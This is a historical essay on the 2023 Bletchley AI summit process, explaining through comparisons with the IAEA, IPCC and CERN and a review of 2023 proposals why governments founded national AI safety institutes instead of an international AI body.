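# Why the Bletchley process produced national institutes rather than an international AI body

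## What an international AI body could have been

The Bletchley process is the series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, together with the reports and agreements they produced. When the British government announced the first summit in June 2023, the press reported that it was considering a global AI authority in London. Others wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). By the time the summit closed on 2 November, Britain and the United States each had an AI safety institute, governments had just commissioned an expert report on the science of AI, and allied countries had reached an agreement about testing AI models. None of these was an international AI body, meaning an organisation with several member states, its own mandate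 and its own staff.

How surprising it is that the Bletchley process produced no international body depends on what such a body would have involved. The summit dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who wanted an international organisation for these models usually had in mind something like the IAEA, the IPCC, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The IAEA began with far less power than it has now.

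### The IAEA: inspection by consent

The IAEA promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy, sets safety standards, and runs checks, called safeguards, that nuclear material does not go into weapons. ABC 17 News reported in December 2025 that it had 181 member states and a staff of about 2,500. All members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote, but a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. Under the IAEA's Statute, some of those seats go to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which in practice keeps the leading nuclear countries on the Board. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds. Members pay for administration and inspections on a scale that follows the one for United Nations dues.

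Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have broad rights, but only where a state has agreed to them. At a safeguarded site they have access at all times to every place, all data and anyone who works with the material. When they find a breach, the agency's Board must report it to the UN Security Council, and it can cut off assistance and call for the return of material the agency supplied. Under its Statute, the agency safeguards its own projects, arrangements between countries at their request, and a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. It has no right under the Statute to inspect a state that neither requests safeguards nor takes its help.

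US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to shrink their arsenals by contributing uranium and other bomb material to a common bank for peaceful use. David Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, describes them in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Prospects changed once the Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955. Twelve governments drafted the agency's statute in eight weeks of early 1956, 81 countries approved it that October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the agency could not start without most of the leading nuclear powers.

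The agency opened in 1957, but Fischer wrote in *Looking back* (1987) that for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The common bank of nuclear material was never created. The United States, which had proposed the agency, instead supplied material under bilateral agreements with its own safeguards. According to Fischer, one of the chief reasons was that many members of Congress wanted to decide for themselves who received it. The Arms Control Association dates the agency's first safeguards agreement to 1959 and its first document on safeguards principles to 1961. The first inspection, of a research reactor in Norway, followed in 1962.

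Inspection became compulsory only through a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. It opened for signature in July 1968 and, according to the IAEA, entered into force in March 1970, more than twelve years after the Statute took effect and sixteen after Eisenhower's speech. The legal basis for these safeguards was a phrase Thailand had proposed in 1956 about a state requesting safeguards on its own activities. Fischer recalls that the more cynical delegates thought the phrase naive, since no sane government would ask to be inspected, and that a late-night committee did not bother to work out how the agency would recover the cost. The five official nuclear powers, including China and the United States, still open to inspection only the civilian activities they choose.

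This history makes the IAEA an awkward model for frontier AI. The United States and China were the two strongest AI powers in 2023, and an agency on the 1970 pattern would have bound nearly everyone except them. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, points out that nuclear inspectors follow highly specific materials, while the inputs of AI are harder to monitor and private companies do most of the development. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can also copy them like any other file. However, Chatham House also notes that frontier models take so much computing power and knowledge that only a few rich countries and laboratories can build them. Inspecting so few sites would be manageable.

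The International Civil Aviation Organization uses a looser form of inspection. It monitors the rules that states enforce at home and certifies the states that meet international standards. Chatham House suggests that a small group of countries could follow this model by agreeing on minimum standards for AI and restricting trade with countries outside the group.

### The IPCC: assessment without regulation

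The IPCC assesses what scientists know about climate change but does not regulate. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and later amended, every member of the United Nations or of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) may take part, and reports should be policy-neutral. The panel tries to reach consensus. If it fails to agree on a report, it explains the differing views and records them on request. The WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and voluntary contributions from governments cover the costs, and scientists write the reports unpaid.

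The IPCC's particular strength lies in how governments endorse its text. Scientists draft a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists who drafted it until the participating countries agree, and the scientists make sure that any change stays consistent with the full report (IPCC, 2024). Governments accept the long report as a whole, without line-by-line discussion. This process takes time, and Chatham House mentions slowness and the lack of binding force as the standard criticisms. But a government that has agreed to every line of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the findings afterwards.

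The panel was also much quicker to set up than the IAEA. EBSCO's reference article dates the idea to 1987, and the governing bodies of the WMO and UNEP founded the panel in 1988 by their own resolutions, without a new treaty that parliaments would have to ratify. The UN General Assembly initially asked it for possible response strategies and elements of a future climate convention, a broader assignment than its present rules might suggest. The first report came out in 1990 and, by the IPCC's own account, played a decisive role in creating the UN climate convention. Governments put their obligations into that convention and its successors, and the panel never acquired regulatory powers.

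### CERN: a shared laboratory

A CERN for AI would have been a research centre that several governments fund and none of them owns. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in a governing Council. Most decisions require a simple majority, the budget requires two thirds, and admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. Members contribute in proportion to their national income. The organisation builds and runs particle accelerators and sponsors joint research. It may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available, although a member state may withhold its own information on security grounds.

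The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a European laboratory in December 1949, and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, took up the idea. In February 1952 European governments signed an agreement that set up a planning council. The Convention was ready for signature in Paris in July 1953 and entered into force on 29 September 1954. Amendments that took effect in 1971 allowed for a second laboratory.

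CERN's duty to publish is the part of its model that fits frontier AI worst. CERN's particle physics has few immediate military uses. Before Bletchley, however, the British government worried that AI might help someone synthesise new bioweapons, and a laboratory that studied such abilities could hardly publish everything it found. A CERN for AI would also have had to compete for staff and computing power with companies that were already ahead of every government.

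| | IAEA | IPCC | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 181 states (2025) | Open to all UN and WMO members | States that existing members admit unanimously |
| May | Set safety standards; inspect where a state agrees | Assess the science for governments | Run laboratories; sponsor joint research |
| May not | Inspect a state that has not agreed | Prescribe policy or regulate | Do military work or keep its results secret |
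| Who pays | Members, on a UN-style scale | WMO, UNEP, voluntary contributions | Members, by national income |
| Decisions | Board majority; two thirds for the budget | Consensus where possible | Council majority; two thirds for the budget |
| Sponsors | United States | WMO and UNEP | European governments, UNESCO |
| First proposal to founding | 1953 to 1957 | 1987 to 1988 | 1949 to 1954 |
| Came later | Compulsory inspections (1970) | No new powers | Second laboratory (1971) |

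Judging by these dates, no AI inspectorate could have been working by November 2023, five months after the first press reports. But at Bletchley governments could have opened negotiations, as Eisenhower did with a single speech, and a panel like the IPCC would have needed only resolutions from existing organisations. Other reasons must therefore have mattered more than the shortage of time.

### What a national institute does

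A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and answers to one state. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found much the same design in each, with a technical staff inside government, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their core work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or supply expert knowledge of dangerous biology. The tests feed into research, technical standards and exchanges with other governments. The mix varies by institute; Japan's planned no research and development of its own, while the American one sat inside the national standards agency. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception to the lack of regulatory powers, since it runs evaluations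 and also regulates the EU's AI market.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and it tests models before their public release. The American institute was far smaller in 2024, with $10 million and around a dozen people.

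An institute without regulatory powers depends on companies to give it access. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped the institutes get it, because a company that refuses risks stricter rules later. But they also report a worry that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality.

The larger difference from the IAEA is who receives the results. An IAEA inspector's findings can go to a Board that includes rival powers, and from there to the Security Council. A national institute reports to its own government, which decides what other governments may see. This appeals strongly to states that worry about secrets. A national institute is also simple to set up, and the British and American governments could create theirs in October and November 2023 by announcing them. Countries without an institute, or without frontier companies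 to test, have to rely on what others choose to share.

### The forums of early 2023

Several organisations already dealt with AI in early 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and collected information on national policies. The Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in 2020, brought experts together for studies and pilot projects; Chatham House singled it out as an effort the new summit would have to coordinate with. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, could agree joint statements and voluntary codes, but the group has no permanent staff. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was drafting an AI treaty that would bind the countries that ratified it. At the United Nations, UNESCO's members had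 adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly could pass resolutions, but neither kind of text is binding. None of these forums had the staff to test a frontier model, and China was a member only of the United Nations.

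## The 2023 calls for an atomic agency or a climate panel for AI

Between April and October 2023, company founders, academics, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the European Commission all proposed a new international body for AI. Most of them named the IAEA or the IPCC as a model, but they disagreed about what the body should do. Some wanted inspectors with power over AI companies, others wanted scientists who would only report, and a few wanted governments to do the most advanced research together in one laboratory.

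### April to June: an agency like the IAEA

On 18 April 2023 *The Economist* published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, supported by governments, large technology companies, academics and the public. The agency would work on both policy and engineering. On misinformation, for instance, it would consider how to penalise people who spread it on a large scale, and build software to measure how much of it comes from AI. Marcus and Reuel left open whether the agency could enforce anything. They named two precedents, the IAEA with its inspection rights and the softer International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members make their own laws, and wrote that getting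 to the right model would take time.

The week before, the investor Ian Hogarth had made a different proposal in the *Financial Times*. According to *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023), he suggested that some AI research might have to go into "the hands of an intergovernmental organization", which would remove the profit motive. Hogarth went on to chair the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce.

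At a US Senate hearing in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the call for an international agency, to the amazement of Marcus, who was testifying beside him. But OpenAI proposed a different kind of agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), dated 22 May. In it, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for future systems far more capable than any that existed. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find such projects. They wanted companies and open-source developers to stay free of licences and audits below the threshold. They also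 wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. The agency would therefore not have dealt with much of what worried Marcus and Reuel, including misinformation.

OpenAI also proposed a sequence in which companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of the future agency's rules, individual countries could then do the same, and the agency would come later. Governments roughly followed the first two steps that autumn, when companies agreed to testing and two governments founded institutes. Nothing shows that they took the sequence from OpenAI, but a government that preferred to delay an international agency could point out that the agency's best-known corporate supporter was also willing to wait.

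UN Secretary-General António Guterres joined the calls on 12 June, telling reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), a Reuters report. However, he added that "only member states can create it". Eisenhower could start the IAEA with a speech because he led a nuclear power that was ready to negotiate. A Secretary-General can appoint advisers, and Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October, as the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) record. But he needed states to ask for any body with powers of its own.

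### The Security Council debate of 18 July

Britain used its July presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI, chaired by Foreign Secretary James Cleverly. In the *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023), circulated beforehand, Britain asked how members could promote safe AI and how the Council could better watch for risks of conflict, but it proposed no new organisation.

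Guterres now went further than he had in June. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), records him welcoming "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity, with the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. These bodies do different jobs, so he had still not chosen one. But he wanted the entity to administer "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is more than the IPCC does.

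None of the fifteen Council members then asked for such an entity. Mozambique said a treaty to govern and monitor AI would be crucial if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework, and Brazil preferred to hold the long-term discussion in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Four of the Council's five permanent members took these positions:

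- Britain wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. Cleverly praised existing efforts, from the OECD to the G7, and announced that Britain would bring world leaders together in the autumn to consider the risks.
- The United States described what it was doing at home, including voluntary guidelines from its standards agency and a White House meeting with AI companies. It asked other states to endorse its draft declaration on military AI and welcomed further discussion, but named no new body.
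- China supported a central coordinating role for the UN, with full participation by developing countries. It was willing to promote "an international mechanism for universal participation", without saying what the mechanism would do, and wanted countries to be free to govern AI according to their national conditions. It also attacked developed countries for building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology.
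- Russia doubted that AI belonged before the Council at all and expected expert discussion of the risks to take years. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," its delegate said.

Speeches in an open session are weak evidence of what governments would have accepted in private. The American silence could have meant indifference or an unwillingness to commit early. Still, an inspectorate for frontier AI would have needed both the United States and China, and neither had asked for one. China, the second-largest AI power, had also complained about clubs, so it would have been openly hostile to a body of Western allies.

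Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that nobody had standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety. He predicted that any failed approach would begin with grand policy ideas unsupported by measurements. On this view, governments had to learn to evaluate models before an international agency could have anything to enforce, and a national institute could begin that work without a treaty.

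### Two academic designs

The most detailed plans of 2023 came from scholars, some of them employed by AI companies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked which tasks had to be done internationally and sketched four bodies to do them. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the expert report commissioned at Bletchley.

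The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to the IAEA. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. The lightest form of checking is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and examine whether countries regulate properly. Inspecting large data centres would be the most intrusive option and the hardest to agree on. Access to AI technology or computing power could encourage countries to join, as could members' restrictions on AI imports from countries without the organisation's certificate. States already keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification.

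Ho and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. International standards take a long time to write, and a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. States may fear that rivals will cheat or that foreign inspectors will steal their secrets. The choice of members, which bears directly on Bletchley, also involves a trade-off. Urgent risks might at first call for a small group of frontier or like-minded states, which can decide quickly, but such a group may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

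The other three bodies would have had no power over anyone:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement in the manner of the IPCC.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and share them with countries that could not afford them. Access would attract members, but it could also spread dangerous abilities, and many poor countries would lack the infrastructure to benefit.
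- An AI Safety Project, on the lines of CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse, because anyone with deep access to a model could copy its weights, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risks arise.

Ho and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to lead a safety project of this kind. They noted that Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce could become a multilateral research effort.

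In August, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) worked out the idea of certification and import bans. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met the international standard, leaving firms and AI projects to national regulators. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. In a stricter version, a country would have to write the ban into its own law to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries still outside. Governments often hesitate to regulate because business may move to a laxer country, but under this scheme the laxer country would lose its export markets.

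The plan covered only civilian AI, because arms control is slow and difficult. A state could therefore keep its certificate while rapidly developing military AI. Customs officers would also need to know which goods had been made using uncertified AI at any stage, which is far harder than knowing where an aeroplane took off. A ban also has little force until some large markets adopt it. In 2023 the United States, home to most frontier companies, relied on voluntary commitments and had no licensing system to certify.

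### September and October: a panel like the IPCC

The prominent proposals became more modest as the Bletchley summit approached. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the G20 summit in India on 10 September that AI needed a body similar to the IPCC, as Research Professional News reported in *Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants IPCC-like body*. Three days later, in her annual speech to the European Parliament, von der Leyen (2023) said that this panel should study both risks and benefits and include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. She also wanted minimum global standards for AI, but did not propose that the panel write them. The EU was finishing its own law, the AI Act, which she called "a blueprint for the whole world".

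On 19 October the *Financial Times* published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and now ran another AI company, Inflection, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They addressed the British summit directly and proposed an International Panel on AI Safety as an "achievable next step". It would regularly report what models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, it would do no research of its own, and it would make no policy proposals. Companies would report to it, and if they withheld access, it would gather public information.

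Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Their proposal left out the line-by-line government approval that makes the IPCC's summaries hard for governments to disown. A panel of independent experts can work faster and more freely, but a government that dislikes its report can ignore it.

A longer version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The Carnegie Endowment published it, and its seven authors included Schmidt and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They ruled out regulatory authority for the panel and wanted it to protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would share detailed information. They expected it to complement "a network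 of safety institutes" that would do the research directly. The summary left long-term funding, governance and broad international support, among other matters, for further discussion. These are much of what governments would have had to settle to found the panel.

Company leaders had by now backed both an inspection agency and a science panel. Neither would have put international limits on the models they were selling in 2023, since the agency OpenAI proposed would have covered only future systems above a high threshold and the panel would have had no powers. That was convenient for the companies, although it does not make the argument for either body wrong.

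Not everyone lowered their demands. In October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a "CERN for AI" that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Everyone else would have to train each model with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, a cap that Miotti and Wasil put at around the size of ChatGPT. The laboratory would also maintain a "kill switch" that governments could use to halt AI development or withdraw a model in an emergency. Before the summit, they told participants that voluntary measures alone would not be enough. Their plan would have required companies to hand over their most valuable work, and no leading AI power had suggested anything like it. Marcus supported both a CERN for AI and an international agency.

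| Main function | Who proposed it in 2023 | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect or limit | OpenAI (May) | Audits and limits on deployment, above a threshold |
| | Trager and colleagues (August) | Certification of countries, backed by import bans |
| Assess the science | von der Leyen (September) | None |
| | Suleyman and colleagues (October) | None |
| Joint research | Miotti and Wasil (October) | Sole right to work at the frontier; a cap on everyone else |
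| Several or undecided | Marcus and Reuel (April) | Left open |
| | Guterres (June, July) | Monitoring, if member states agreed |
| | Ho and colleagues (July) | Compliance checks in one of four bodies |

### The nuclear analogy

The most common objection to an IAEA for AI was that inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because a model is a file rather than a scarce, radioactive material like uranium. Guterres himself told the Security Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, April 2023) noted that uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. It added that AI inspectors might have to detect cheating from limited access to code, chips or models, which nuclear inspectors never had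 to do.

Baker nevertheless thought that verification could borrow from nuclear practice. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, so a treaty could keep accounts of them as the IAEA does of uranium. Ho and colleagues similarly wrote in July that oversight of data centres may reveal large training runs. Sastry and colleagues later developed the comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a weapon, and computing power must be used for training before it yields a capable model. The match is inexact, since chips are where training happens and the material is data. But some steps in the chip supply chain have only one supplier, which may make chips easier to control than uranium. Sastry and colleagues also observe that nuclear weapon designs are information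 and easy to copy, but that having this information has often not been enough to build a bomb.

Counting chips could show who can train a frontier model, but it would reveal little about who holds one that has already been trained. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats the release of weights as a danger without a direct nuclear parallel, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists copying among the important limits of the analogy. Falling costs are a further difficulty. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027. Inspectors would have to monitor ever more sites or accept that they could no longer control models as dangerous as last year's.

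Chip counting also posed a political problem. In 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using export controls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which proposes combining checks built into chips with oversight like the IAEA's, concedes that export controls belong to states and that an AI agency would depend on states acting together. The countries with the best means of enforcing an AI treaty were the ones that China accused of obstructing other countries' technology. The critics of 2023 were probably too pessimistic about the technical feasibility of inspection, but persuading China to join would have been very hard.

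Other critics questioned the nuclear precedent. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Stewart that nuclear controls grew over decades in response to crises and formed a patchwork. Baker similarly argued that governments negotiated nuclear verification after seeing what the weapons could do, while some AI risks were still speculative. Another critic wrote that the IAEA model had "already failed". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers that the agency's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that 92 percent of UN members now belong to it. That is a fair defence of the IAEA, but it supports founding a weak agency early and waiting for it to grow, which offered little reassurance to people who expected dangerous systems within a few years.

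### The climate analogy

Free-market critics worried more about an AI panel having too much authority than too little. After the summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, carried a Forbes article titled *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative" and repeated complaints that the IPCC suffers from groupthink and lets governments pick sympathetic authors. It also raised the concern that an AI panel might end up approving models before their release. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* attacked Marcus and Reuel's stronger agency on similar grounds, warning that a government could monitor people's use of AI and punish them for unapproved uses. Suleyman and his co-authors had tried to address such fears by giving their panel no regulatory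 role.

Ho and colleagues worried more that there might be too little research for a panel to summarise. The IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023, and experts disagreed about whether AI could threaten human survival. Without an established discipline to draw on, experts nominated by governments would find it harder to resist political pressure. A broad membership would make the panel more legitimate but less likely to agree.

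Speed was the other problem. The IPCC took two years to produce its first report, long enough for the models in an AI report to be out of date. Ho and colleagues suggested that a commission could organise conferences, publish research agendas and recruit people working at the cutting edge, but doubted that it could build consensus effectively, especially with a politically broad membership. They thought the pace of AI might instead call for less institutionalised advisory panels with less political authority. The expert report that governments commissioned at Bletchley was close to this approach.

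## Britain's hope for a global AI authority in London, May to September 2023

In March 2023 the British government had no plan for a new international organisation. Its white paper on a "pro-innovation approach" to AI relied on existing regulators and proposed no new legal requirements. The government thought specific rules for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were "premature" because they might stifle innovation. At most, it might one day require companies to report models above a certain size. Abroad, it would work through the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, using each for what it did best.

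By late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was discussing AI as a possible threat to human existence. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and possible ways to collaborate internationally on safety and regulation. The three companies agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. Two days before the meeting, OpenAI had called for an international agency like the IAEA, but the statement does not mention one and presents the white paper as current policy.

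### The press reports of early June

On 31 May, The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) reported that Sunak would tell US President Joe Biden in Washington the following week that he wanted Britain to take a key part in an international agreement on how to develop AI. An agreement does not require an organisation, but *The Times* reported the idea of one on 3 June. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), a news agency summary of that story, lists a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA in Vienna, among the ideas "under consideration in Downing Street". An unnamed minister thought Britain was "the best place" for any new body because many leading companies already had a strong presence there.

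The plans were at an early stage, but if Sunak went ahead, the government might recruit rapidly to get the authority running. Hiring staff is not enough to found an international agency like the IAEA, which depends on governments ratifying its statute. If recruitment was enough to open the authority, the government was thinking of a British body, which other countries might join or use later.

Other outlets reported that the proposals also included a research laboratory. Fox News relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sunak wanted a "CERN for AI". Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* named the IAEA and CERN as inspirations, and quoted Sajid Javid, a former Chancellor, who wanted a regulator and "ethical research backed by western governments". Javid's version would have excluded China from the start. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*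 described a three-part "grand plan" of a summit, a watchdog and a research body, and predicted a warm reception in Washington. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) said more cautiously that Sunak "harbors hopes" of a global watchdog in London.

### Washington, 7 and 8 June

Sunak announced only one of the three parts, the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on 7 June, promised a meeting of "key countries", technology companies and researchers to agree on measures for evaluating and monitoring the most significant risks. It also said Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" working on an international framework. It included endorsements from the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty, and from a Microsoft vice-president. The Council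 on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that Sunak was already facing criticism for quoting only technology executives and apparently sidelining academics and civil society.

In Washington, Sunak had to argue that a mid-sized country outside the European Union could lead on AI. He told broadcasters that British influence was not waning and pointed to his meeting with the three company heads, Bloomberg reported. He told the BBC that on investment, research and the number of companies, "other than the US there's no other democratic country that has that strength". He also thought Britain was well placed to help develop a "global architecture for regulation", according to LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023), a Press Association report.

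The next day, in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) warmly endorsed Sunak, saying that the United States was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall" and that there was "no country we have greater faith in" to negotiate a way through. Biden did not say clearly what Britain would lead. He spoke of "a proposal" and then, in a sentence he left unfinished, of "a group of nations" that would work out how to deal with AI. His one specific wish was for watermarks on everything AI produces, and he introduced it as an overstatement.

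A reporter asked Sunak how regulating AI would differ from the world's efforts on climate change. Sunak could have used the question to propose an agency, but he cited COP, the annual UN climate conference, as an example of countries working together and said that AI needed the same urgency. COP has a treaty behind it, but it is a recurring negotiation among governments and does not carry out inspections.

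The written results were equally modest and included no plan for an international authority or a shared laboratory. In the UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration*, an economic agreement mostly about trade, supply chains and technology, the two countries promised to speed up their cooperation on safe AI. The United States welcomed the summit and committed "to attend at a high level". Both governments welcomed the work of the OECD, the UN, the G7 and other existing forums and recognised "the need to go further". The UK government's official account of the meeting, *PM and President Biden of the USA meeting* (2023), also records that the leaders agreed to accelerate international cooperation.

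Nothing in the public record shows that Sunak asked Biden for the authority, so we can't conclude that Biden turned it down. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) judged that Sunak had had "limited success" in his pitch for British leadership. That seems a little harsh. Fox News cites a March *Politico* report that the Biden administration had quietly rebuffed repeated British requests for more dialogue on AI standards. Three months later, Britain had the president's public backing and a promise of high-level attendance, though for a meeting rather than an institution.

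### Briefings, speeches and policy

Sunak came closest to publicly asking for the authority after he returned. Opening London Tech Week on 12 June, he said he wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). His office had released the line in advance, and The Independent took it as an offer to host a global regulator (*Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*). That is a natural reading, since regulation would need a regulator in Britain to have its geographical home there. However, he said this straight after announcing the summit, and he proposed no regulator anywhere in the speech. He was more concrete about the companies, which had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

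Three weeks later, Sunak lowered expectations. He told the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister, that the summit was "about just bringing people together". *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation* (Hayward, 2023) contrasted this with media suggestions that the summit would create a powerful agency.

No published British proposal for the authority has come to light. It does not appear in the white paper, the summit announcement or the Atlantic Declaration. Britain also did not use an obvious chance to launch it in July, when it chaired the Security Council's debate on AI. The evidence for the proposal therefore consists of press reports from the days before a foreign trip, based largely on unnamed sources, and one ambiguous sentence in a speech. Nobody reported a budget, a list of members or a legal basis.

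*The Times* and Bloomberg both reported the idea of a global AI authority, the *Financial Times* reported a related one, and Sunak's words in June suggested similar thinking. That is enough to believe that Downing Street discussed it. Governments commonly sound out allies before they publish anything, so the lack of a document does not prove that ministers were not serious. But without one, other governments had no British text to accept or reject, and no negotiation over the authority is known to have begun.

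### Why Britain wanted the role

Brexit had left Britain out of some of the most important conversations about AI. The United States and the EU discussed technology policy in their Trade and Technology Council, which met in Sweden in May 2023 without Britain. The EU was also finishing the AI Act, which companies would have to obey to sell there. *UK to host world's first AI summit*, an AFP report in the Manila Bulletin, noted that Britain hoped to host a future world regulator while Washington and Brussels were "already forging ahead" with their own dialogue. An institution in London would have made other governments come to Britain to discuss AI.

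Sunak presented the same situation as an advantage. At the White House he acknowledged that some people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU, and said it could now regulate new technologies "more quickly and flexibly". The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, a digest of press comment, includes the argument that Britain offered "a temperate middle ground" between onerous regulation in Europe and a more permissive approach in the United States.

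Britain was also the only European country with a leading frontier AI laboratory. Google had just combined its AI research under Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had announced London offices. According to the government, the AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. In his London Tech Week speech, Sunak presented his strategy for safe AI as part of making Britain the best country in the world for technology, and argued that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety". Safety policy was thus partly industrial policy, and a regulator in London might have attracted more AI companies to the city.

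On 13 June former Prime Minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague recommended a new national laboratory, partly to reduce Britain's reliance on a single firm, DeepMind (Times Higher Education, *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, 2023). They called it a "Cern for AI", although CERN belongs to its member states and their laboratory would have belonged to Britain. Because the label was used so loosely, a newspaper report that Sunak favoured a CERN for AI is little evidence of whether he wanted other governments to share control.

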